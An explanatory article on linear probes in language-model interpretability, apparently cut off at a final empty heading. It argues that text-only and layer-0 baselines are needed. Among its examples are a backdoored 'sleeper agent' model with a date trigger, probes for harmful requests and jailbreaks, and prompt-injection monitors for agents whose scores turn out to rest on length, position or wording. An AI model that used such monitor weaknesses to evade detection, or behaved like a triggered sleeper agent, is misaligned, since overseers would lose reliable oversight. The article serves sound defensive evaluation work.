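# Input-layer baselines in probing studies: telling what a network computes from what its input already shows

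## What a probe is and what its accuracy can show

A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a statement is true. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training set, the activations must contain information that correlates with the property. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used such results to argue about what language models represent and in which layers.

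The argument has a gap, because every activation comes from the input, and the input may already show the property. A probe for past tense can do well by picking up the ending "-ed", and a probe for toxic comments by picking up swear words. A shallow feature is a property of the input that can be read without the processing under study. When a shallow feature predicts the probe's label, the study has input leakage, and the probe's score is real but does not show what the network computed. Input-layer baselines are comparisons that expose this leakage.

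### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in a table. These embeddings make up layer 0. At layer 0, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, though some models also add a vector for the token's position.

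The layers come next. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can take in the word "river" from earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the state after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation steps:

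$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_0(x)$ its embeddings, and $h'_k(x)$ the state of layer $k$ after attention and before the feed-forward block. The embeddings, the first term, stay in the sum at every depth. Unless a later layer writes something that cancels them, a probe at layer 20 can still identify the word at that position. Its accuracy may therefore not depend on anything the twenty layers in between computed.

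Here, a representation is the vector or vectors that the probe receives, at a stated layer and token position. Many studies use the last token's vector, because in models that process text from left to right, only the last position can draw on the whole text. Others use pooling, which combines the vectors of several tokens into one, for example by averaging.

### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher collects texts with known labels, runs each one through the frozen network, stores the representation at the chosen layer and sets some of the examples aside. On the rest she fits

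$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the representation, $w$ holds one weight for each of its coordinates and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe answers "yes" for every vector that lies far enough along it. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the softmax version, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. They pointed out that the fitting problem is convex, so there are no local minima for the training to get stuck in.

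Researchers score a probe on examples held out from training. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly by chance, so training accuracy shows very little. When one class is much rarer than the other, researchers often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

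Fitting a separate probe at each layer gives an accuracy-by-layer curve, which plots held-out accuracy (or error) against layer number. Alain and Bengio drew one for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probes' error was 99% at the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next. This fall in error probably comes mostly from the network's computation, but the probe at the input had much less to work with than the later ones. Early layers hold too many numbers for a probe of reasonable size, so on this network Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of the image down to a single number. That leaves 2,048 numbers after the last block but only three at the input, one for each colour. The 99% therefore shows how badly a linear probe does with three colour values, not how well one could do with the pixels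 themselves.

### Why a high score is weak evidence

Call the label $Y$, the input $X$ and the representation $R$. The network computes $R$ from $X$ and from nothing else that varies between examples, so $R$ can be related to $Y$ only by way of $X$. Mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

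$$Y \to X \to R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$$

No layer can add information about the label that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of the savannah. The photograph contains at most one bit of information about whether it shows a lion, and the network cannot increase that amount.

Layers apparently throw away almost no information about the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if BERT, an early language model from Google, never gives two sentences the same vectors, then the inequality becomes an equality, $I(Y;R) = I(Y;X)$. They assumed this condition without proving it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for left-to-right transformers, the kind behind today's chatbots. Under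 mild conditions, two different prompts produce different last-token vectors with probability one over the random starting weights, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also searched for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the vectors at a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

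So the representation contains the information about the label before anyone trains a probe, even when the weights are random. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. The theorem limits what a successful probe can show just as much, since the information would be there whatever the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues argued the strongest version of this point, that a perfect probe would give us insight into the language but none into the representations.

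The bound applies to the text as a whole. At layer 0, a word's vector holds information about that word only. Attention can add information from neighbouring words, so the information about a label at one position can grow with depth, but the information in all positions taken together cannot.

Probing is useful largely because data can contain information that is hard to extract. For example, a document and an encrypted copy of it carry the same information about any label, such as whether the document is a contract, because with unlimited computing time one could turn either into the other. But a simple classifier over word counts could easily sort plain documents by that label and could only guess on encrypted ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built on this example to define V-information, which counts only the information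 that a stated family of classifiers can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when someone processes the data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies this to networks, noting that a learned representation cannot have more information about the label than the input has, but can have more usable information.

The same distinction between having information and extracting it appears in work on recovering prompts from activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the activations as determining the prompt, with the difficulty being to compute it. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests on 20-token prompts, a gradient-guided search took 28 seconds on average, while trying candidate tokens in random order took over an hour.

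A probe measures how easily a label can be read from a network's vectors, which is informative only when compared with how easily it can be read from the input. If a label is hard to read from the input but easy to read from a later layer, the network has done the computation that made it easier. Many labels are already easy to read from the input, and for those, high accuracy at layer 20 shows only that the network has kept them readable. English part of speech is close to this case. Pimentel and colleagues put the uncertainty about a word's tag at 3.61 bits. Their probe removed 3.38 of those bits with BERT's vectors and 3.22 with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Without the fastText comparison, the BERT result would have seemed to show much more about BERT than it does.

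### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

Papers that report a probe's accuracy tend to slide between four different claims. Each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What it asserts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read the property from the representation | Chance |
| Computed | The network's layers made it readable | The same probe at layer 0 |
| Learned | Training made the layers do so | The same probe on an untrained network |
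| Used | The network's output depends on it | The output with and without an intervention on the representation |

Most of these claims do not imply one another. A network can use a word's identity directly from the embedding without having computed anything. A layer can also compute a property that nothing later in the network uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing.

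Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a sentence mentions an animal. The dataset has 2,000 sentences, half of which mention one, and the probe's input is the average of all token vectors at layer 12. The probe scores 98% on held-out sentences. Chance is 50%, so the property is decodable at that layer. If nine in ten sentences had lacked an animal, always answering "no" would have scored 90%, and the probe's accuracy would have to be compared with that figure instead of 50%.

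Next she trains the same probe on the averaged embeddings at layer 0 and gets 97%. This is expected, because "dog", "horse" and "salmon" each have their own embedding, and a linear probe only has to find a direction that such words share. The twelve layers of processing add one percentage point, which is within the noise for a test set this size, so these sentences give her no evidence that the network computed anything. Harder sentences might provide some. "The crane waded off" mentions an animal and "the crane broke down" does not, but "crane" has the same vector at layer 0 in both. Suppose she collects many such pairs, makes sure that no single surrounding word gives away the answer, and gets 55% at layer 0 and 90% at layer 12. That gain would show that the layers combined the word with its context.

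The layers may do this without having learned to, because the architecture mixes words together even with random weights. Random processing can help a probe a good deal. Alain and Bengio saw the error on handwritten digits fall from 8% to 2% through the layers of an untrained network. So the researcher trains a new probe on a copy of her model with random weights. Training accounts for most of the gain if the new probe reaches 60% on the crane sentences, and for almost none if it reaches 88%.

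A researcher has to intervene on the network to test whether it uses what a probe found, because the probe's accuracy doesn't show this. For example, she gives the network "The crane waded off and spread its", removes the component along the probe's direction $w$ from the layer-12 vectors, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether "wings" has become less likely as the next word. A clear drop, larger than the one from removing a random direction, is evidence that the network uses what the probe found. The absence of a drop is less conclusive, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

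### Where probing came from, and its uses now

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the standard account of the method's limits, traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks and called the classifiers "probes". They compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups probed sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. For example, *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for simple properties of sentences and ran them on three kinds of encoder trained in eight ways.

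Researchers used probes because nobody knew what these vectors held, but they often concluded more than the method could support. Belinkov quotes papers of the time that took a failed probe as a sign that the property was absent, and he notes that early work mostly assumed that a network uses what a probe can find. Some studies compared their probes with always guessing the most common class or with fixed word vectors, and others used randomised networks, but there was no agreed set of baselines.

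Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use probes to study models and to monitor them. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and generating hypotheses to test with interventions, but they advise against judging a system's safety from probe results. *LPASS* (2025) uses linear probes to find security holes in code, and mentions other uses such as studying hallucinations and reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its example of a property to probe for is the number of lines in a piece of code, which anyone can get by counting line breaks.

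The same difficulty arises in monitoring, where more is at stake. Barez and colleagues highlight a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in its prompt sets off harmful behaviour. A linear detector, built from pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. The survey defends this use on the grounds that a safety filter only has to detect, not explain. That is reasonable, but in the survey's own example the trigger is the year 2024 in place of 2023, and a text search for the year would flag the same prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the detector without using the trigger, which counts in its favour. Still, the score cannot show whether the detector responds to an intention to misbehave or to some other effect of the changed date on the activations.

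## Checking whether the text alone gives the label away

A text-only baseline classifies inputs from their text, or from facts about the text such as its length, without access to the network. The text search for a year that would have flagged the sleeper agent's prompts is one example. Such a baseline is the easiest check on a probe, and a researcher can run it before extracting any activations.

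### Running the comparison

The researcher keeps the examples, the labels and the split into training and test data that she used for the probe, and trains an ordinary classifier on the text. She then scores both on the same test examples. Because different shallow features need different classifiers to expose them, she trains several and compares the probe with the best:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{score}(\text{probe}) - \max_b\, \mathrm{score}(\text{baseline } b)$$

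The usual choice for a first baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. In its common form, the number for word $w$ in text $d$ is

$$x_{w,d} = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of $\log 1 = 0$, and a word that occurs in ten gets $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ each time it appears. Rare words therefore count for more, and "the" counts for almost nothing. The logistic regression has the same formula as the probe, with these numbers in place of the activations. Naive Bayes is simpler still. It estimates how often each word occurs in each class, multiplies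 those frequencies over the words of a new text, and picks the class that makes the text more likely.

Trying every layer and reporting the best one favours the probe in the comparison. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, takes the highest of 29 layers and the highest of four baselines, and warns that this selection alone gives a slightly positive margin when the activations add nothing. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation within the training data, so the test examples don't influence the choice.

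### The routes by which a label leaks

| Route | Example | Cheapest classifier that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | Toxic comments contain swear words | Logistic regression on TF-IDF counts, or Naive Bayes; for labels of individual words, such as part of speech, each word's most frequent label in the training data |
| Words with similar meanings | The training data has "rifle" and the test data "pistol" | Logistic regression on sentence embeddings from a separate model |
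| Template | Every attack opens with the same phrase | The word-count classifier with pairs and triples of words, or with short runs of characters |
| Length | Attacks add text to the prompt | Logistic regression on the number of tokens |
| Position | Attacks always arrive at the same step of a conversation | Logistic regression on the step number |
| Number of answer options | Maths questions list ten options and history questions four | The number of options alone |
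| Source dataset | All the harmless examples come from one collection of emails | Each dataset's most frequent label |

The baselines for length, position, number of options and source dataset are metadata-only classifiers, which use none of the words in the text. Some take only one number as input.

Leaks are often less obvious than swear words. Kazei describes one in studies that probe whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. Many of these studies mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the later questions wrong, and they tend to name a recent year, such as 2025. A probe that seems to detect whether the model knows the answer may only be detecting the year in the question.

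Word counts can't capture similarity of meaning, because they treat "rifle" and "pistol" as unrelated. *Structured but Silent* (2026) addresses this with E5, a separate network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The study probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time, while E5 and a classifier on word sequences each got about 62%. Comparing a probe with E5 is a harder test than comparing it with word counts. A tie with E5 would show that the probed model offers nothing on this label beyond what a general-purpose sentence encoder provides. It would not prove that the label is shallow, because E5 does plenty of processing itself.

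### Probes for harmful requests

Text-only baselines have cast particular doubt on probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on the last token's vector at the last layer, using pairs of datasets, one harmful and one ordinary. The probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts correctly. A naive Bayes classifier using only short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

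Two classifiers can reach similar scores by different means, so this near-tie does not yet show that the probes relied on wording. To test that, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to ask for something harmless while keeping their grammar and length. The probes had labelled at least 98.6% of the original prompts harmful, and they still labelled 63% to 92% of the rewritten ones harmful, an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so phrasing had caused most of the errors. Alarming vocabulary caused others, since the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions that contain such words.

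These results are better evidence about the training data than about the networks. In each training set, harmful content appeared with certain phrasing and certain words, so a probe could fit the labels equally well using any of them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on four datasets. Two of those datasets contain only harmful prompts, and probes trained on other data caught at most 43% of them. The models evidently had access to information that the probes missed. It is less clear whether that information was harmfulness itself, because this test used the original prompts, not the rewritten ones.

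*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms that word counts alone can predict some labels well. Logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic comments and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On sentiment, however, a probe transferred from another model reached 0.97, about 13 points higher than the word-count baseline.

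A fairer test uses prompts whose words do not determine the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful prompts with similar words. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, and always tested on a group left out of training. Of his four text-only baselines, prompt length scored an AUROC of 0.51, single words 0.68, single words with word pairs also 0.68, and runs of three to five characters 0.73. He then tested the XSTest-trained probes and text classifier on OR-Bench, an independent set of 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

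| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes outscore the text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, their lead ranges from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the two uncertainty intervals overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flag 29% to 42% of the benign prompts, so they respond in part to how harmful a request sounds. Tsatsos concludes that the probes "only partly" detect anything beyond the wording.

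Even the XSTest lead probably makes the probes look better than they are. When a word counter is trained on seven groups, its training data may not contain the alarming words in the eighth. It also has only a few hundred examples, which is very little for a method that starts with no knowledge of the language. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF score on toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. The network behind a probe has already learned from its training text which words are similar. Some of the lead could therefore come from the meanings of individual words rather than context, and none of Tsatsos's four baselines tests for this.

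The choice of harmless examples matters at least as much as the choice of baseline. When Tsatsos also ranked the toxic OR-Bench prompts against ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998. With only these harmless examples, the probes would have looked like nearly perfect detectors of harm.

### Probes for prompt injection

In datasets of attacks on agents, length and position can reveal more about the label than the words do. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by reading emails or paying bills. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the agent will read. An injection usually adds text, so attacked conversations tend to be longer than clean ones.

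*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared probes on an agent that operates web pages with a metadata-only classifier. The classifier received four numbers: the step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same step. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 both for injections in the page's text and for those in tool outputs, while the probes, which used 107,520 numbers, reached 0.705 and 0.771 respectively.

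Li and colleagues themselves qualify that perfect score. The length difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so the classifier could not fail. Deployed monitors also have no clean version of a page to compare with. Their other comparison, against harmless inserted text of roughly the same length, is more informative about the probes. The text-injection probes scored about 0.36 on it, so they usually ranked the harmless insertion as more suspicious than the attack.

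The same study shows that a metadata baseline cannot catch cues in the image itself. When the attack was a banner drawn on the screenshot, it added almost no text to the prompt. The baseline using the four metadata numbers scored 0.614 and the probe scored 0.998, so the probe easily passed the metadata test. Li and colleagues then drew gibberish in a banner of the same size, position and colour. The probe also scored 0.998 at separating these screenshots from clean ones, but only 0.489, close to guessing, at ranking the malicious banner against the gibberish. It scored 0.718 when the malicious banner was compared with one containing a harmless command, so it may have picked up some meaning. All these comparisons are rough because there were only 20 test cases of each kind. Li and colleagues conclude that a high score supports the claim that the probe tells clean inputs from this attack on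 this data, but not that it detects malicious content.

The leak also appears in other agents. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a mean held-out AUROC of 0.964 for linear probes at four layers. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) re-examined the evaluation behind such scores, using six open models in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The positive examples in that evaluation are moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven statistics of the conversation, four for position and three for length. It reached 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model, and the position statistics alone reached 0.80 to 0.86.

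They then built harmless test cases that share the shallow features of the attacks. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. In applications included in their training data, the standard probes still ranked attacks above their clean twins fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had picked up part of the injection. But at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. The training data was then expanded with cases of both kinds, other moments from clean conversations, and attacks stripped of their formatting. This made the shallow features a less reliable guide to the label, and the rates fell to 17% and 11% with the models unchanged.

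Kale and Vishwanath also gave the same examples to a TF-IDF classifier that read only the latest tool output. It flagged 81% of the look-alikes when trained on the standard data and 4% when trained on the improved data. With the improved data, it ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the probe. On attacks without the usual formatting, the probe scored 0.98 and the classifier 0.95.

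### When the dataset gives away the label

Large safety benchmarks usually combine many existing datasets, and often all the prompts from one source have the same label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The class shares that Fomin lists imply that a classifier that saw only the name of a prompt's source, and answered with that source's most common label, would be right about 90% of the time, compared with about 53% for always answering "harmless".

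A probe does not see the name of the source, but it can infer it. A classifier on the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified the dataset with 89% accuracy. An ordinary test set cannot expose this route, because its prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin's remedy is to leave out one dataset $D_i$ at a time, train on all the others and test on the one left out:

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

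Here $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the probe trained without $D_i$. On Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

The drop shows how far the ordinary test overstates performance on new data, but Fomin's evidence does not establish that the whole drop comes from probes recognising sources. He found 14 features, among the 50 with the largest weights in a related classifier, whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise did not close the gap either. New datasets also contain new kinds of attack, which a probe could miss even if it had learned something real about the old kinds.

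### What a tie with the text means

Researchers disagree about how much a tie should count against a probe, mainly because they use probes for different purposes.

For claims about what a network represents, Kazei counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline by more than the noise. He applied this strict rule to 784 factual questions and the small model Qwen3-1.7B, reading the activations before the model produced its first word. His baselines were TF-IDF, hand-made features such as length and year, those features plus the topic, and all of these features plus the question writer's category for expected difficulty. When he predicted whether the answer would be correct, the probe's margin was 2.4 percentage points on all questions and −2.5 on the obscure ones, within the noise. When he predicted whether the model would refuse or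 make something up, the margin was 7.4 points. On two other question sets, probes on Llama 3.2 3B passed the test for correctness, beating the baselines by 21 to 25 points. The test is a little stricter than a comparison with the text alone, because the difficulty category comes from the design of the dataset, and a classifier would not necessarily recover it from the words.

Under this rule, a tie removes the evidence but doesn't prove that the network has computed nothing. The network may hold a rich representation of harm that the dataset can't reveal, because the wording predicts harm in every example. *Why2Speak* uses its text baseline in this limited way when it probes for whether a model will intervene or stay silent. Before the model has reasoned in writing, the probes barely beat TF-IDF on the prompt, and *Why2Speak* treats this as a reason not to claim that the model has already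 decided. After the reasoning, the probes do far better than the baseline, but they can then draw on text that the baseline never received. If the written reasoning states the decision, TF-IDF might catch up once it is given that text too, so the baseline at that point should include everything the model has written so far.

Someone who has to stop attacks may not care whether a detector relies on words, as long as it works on attacks that were not in its training data. David and Fomin (2026) take this position openly in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They judge probes by how well they rank prompts from datasets left out of training, and do not claim that the probes detect actual harmfulness. They found that adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify the input raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points. On two of three models, asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked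 as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". This would be a problem for a theory of how models represent malice, but it does not matter for choosing a filter.

The practical position still requires a text-only comparison, because a word counter takes less compute to run than a large model. The probe and the text-only method also have to be tested on the same new data. Fomin compared his probe with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta that reads text. At similar false-alarm rates, the probe caught 53% of indirect injections and LlamaGuard caught 27%, while LlamaGuard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe caught 65%. Because the two were trained on different data, the comparison may help someone choosing a detector but cannot show what the activations add.

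Kale and Vishwanath trained their text filter, a word counter, on the same data as their probe. Which one caught more attacks in new applications depended on how the threshold was set. With a threshold set on the old applications, the probe flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the text filter flagged 38%. With a threshold set on the new application's own normal traffic, the text filter flagged 87% and the probe 74%. An operator who could collect normal traffic before turning the monitor on would therefore have caught more of these attacks with the text filter.

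## The embedding-only baseline

A word counter and a probe differ in their inputs, in the type of classifier, and in how much training went into producing those inputs, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. The embedding-only baseline keeps the classifier fixed by training the same probe on layer 0. A better score at a later layer then points to something the layers in between did. The baseline takes almost no extra work, because a researcher who extracts activations can save layer 0 in the same run.

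### Running the probe at layer 0

The researcher keeps the examples, the labels, the split into training and test data, the type of probe and the pooling, and changes only the layer. The result is the gain over the input:

$$G_\ell = \mathrm{score}(\text{probe on } h_\ell) - \mathrm{score}(\text{probe on } h_0)$$

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, call this difference "sensitivity", following Chen and colleagues (2021). They trained small models on artificial sentences that followed English grammar but had no meaning. They then probed the models on real English for the shape of each sentence's parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. A linear probe predicted how the tree's depth changes from word to word with 60.6% accuracy at layer 0, 76.0% after one layer and 80.3% at the best layer, about 20 points above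 layer 0.

The 60.6% is less impressive than it looks. Whole trees built from layer 0 had an F1 score below 41%, where F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. Always branching to the right, regardless of the words, gets just under 40%. The best layer reached 69%.

Tuning every layer's probe the same way means running the same search at each layer, though the chosen settings may differ. Activations usually grow with depth, and most logistic regression software penalises large weights by default. A probe needs larger weights to read smaller vectors, so a fixed penalty can put the layer 0 probe at a disadvantage. To avoid this, the researcher rescales each coordinate to the same spread, as measured on the training data, and tries the same range of penalties at each layer.

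Whether a deeper layer beats the embedding baseline can depend on the size of the training set. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words from either layer 0 of BERT or layer 6, the best layer for the task. Layer 0 did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 overtook it only with more. They suggest that word identity is cleaner at layer 0, so a probe learns easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, sooner there.

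The width of the vectors also affects the comparison. In ELMo, an older model, layer-0 vectors are half as wide as layer-1 vectors. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the width of the layer-0 vectors by joining each to a copy of itself, which adds no information, layer 0 stayed ahead of layer 1 up to about 2,000 examples. A small or negative gain from a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence that the layers add nothing, so it helps to plot the gain against the number of training examples.

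### Two probes on Gemma 3 1B

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, made the comparison for two labels on Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model with 26 layers. This is one researcher's blog post, with small datasets and no peer review, but the two results differ sharply enough to make a good worked example.

In one experiment, Leung probed for sentiment, using fixed templates filled with positive or negative adjectives. This gave 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts, balanced between the classes, and no adjective in the test prompts appeared in training. The probe's input was the average of the token vectors, taken at layer 0 and after each of the 26 layers. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and through most of the network, dipping to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers, which amounts to one or two mistakes on the 48 test prompts.

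The probe could label adjectives that it had never seen because embeddings of words with similar meanings lie close together. Within one template of $T$ tokens, only the adjective changes, so the average at layer 0 is

$$\bar h_0 = \frac{1}{T}\,(e_{\text{adj}} + c)$$

where $e_{\text{adj}}$ is the adjective's embedding and $c$ is the sum of the embeddings of the other tokens, the same for every prompt made from that template. A probe trained on "wonderful" finds a direction in which positive adjectives lie, and "glorious" lies in that direction too. Keeping the test words out of training stops the probe from memorising words but leaves this route open. Gemma may well process sentiment somewhere in its layers, but this dataset can't show where, because the probe never needed the layers.

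A perfect score on 48 prompts also leaves room for a fair number of errors. If the probe's true accuracy is $p$, it gets 48 independent prompts right with probability $p^{48}$. Setting this to 5% gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$p = 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.94$$

So the result is compatible with a probe that mislabels about one new prompt in sixteen. The true lower bound on accuracy is probably smaller, because prompts that share an adjective are not independent. If the 48 prompts came from twelve adjectives in four templates each, and the probe got each adjective either always right or always wrong, there would be only twelve independent cases and the bound would drop to $0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$.

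### A label that no single word gives away

In the other experiment, Leung chose a label that depends on two words together. A prompt counts as positive if it has a positive adjective or a negation, but not both. This is an exclusive or (XOR).

| Adjective | Negated | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | No | wonderful | Positive |
| Positive | Yes | not wonderful | Negative |
| Negative | No | terrible | Negative |
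| Negative | Yes | not terrible | Positive |

No classifier that gives each word a score and adds the scores up can get all four rows right. Let $a_+$ be the score of the positive adjective, $a_-$ that of the negative one, $n$ that of "not", and $c$ the total for everything else. The classifier answers "positive" when the sum is above zero, so the two positive rows require

$$a_+ + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a_- + n + c > 0$$

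and the two negative rows require

$$a_+ + n + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a_- + c < 0$$

Adding the two conditions in each line gives $a_+ + a_- + n + 2c > 0$ from one line and $a_+ + a_- + n + 2c < 0$ from the other, which is a contradiction.

A linear probe on averaged embeddings is a classifier of this kind. Multiplying its score by the number of tokens $T$ doesn't change the sign, and

$$T\,(w^\top \bar h_0 + b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(w^\top e_t + b)$$

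which is again a sum with one term for each token.

The proof rules out a perfect score at layer 0, but not a good one. A classifier that answers "positive" only for positive adjectives without "not" gets three of the four rows right, or 75%. The layer-0 probe scored 0.500 because each adjective in Leung's data appears equally often with and without "not". Both classes therefore have the same average vector, so cross-entropy is lowest with all the weights at zero, and the probe gives every prompt a probability of one half. If "not terrible" had been rare in the data, layer 0 could have scored well above chance on the same label.

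Accuracy on the 64 test prompts was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 at layers 1 through 7, and it reached 1.000 by layer 8. Guessing on 64 prompts typically misses 0.5 by about six points, so the first three values are hard to tell from chance, but the rise is clear from layer 4. Accuracy stayed near chance in a control with shuffled labels, but Leung did not test whether it would also rise across the layers of an untrained copy of Gemma.

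The layers need to add surprisingly little to produce this curve. Write $a = 1$ for a positive adjective and $n = 1$ for a negation, and 0 otherwise. The label is then

$$y = a + n - 2an$$

The embeddings already supply $a$ and $n$, so adding one feature that marks a negated positive adjective makes the label linear. A short program with a list of positive words and a rule for "not" would also get every prompt right. The experiment shows that Gemma's layers perform a small computation, combining the two words into a form that a linear probe can read.

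Leung notes that the curve does not show where in the network the combination happens. *How Language Models Compute Negation* approaches that question by intervening on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models as they process negated factual statements. In those models, negation first merges with information about the statement's relation and reaches the final position only in the middle to late layers. A probe on the last token could therefore show a later rise than Leung's probe, which averaged over all positions.

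### When the baseline sees less than the probe

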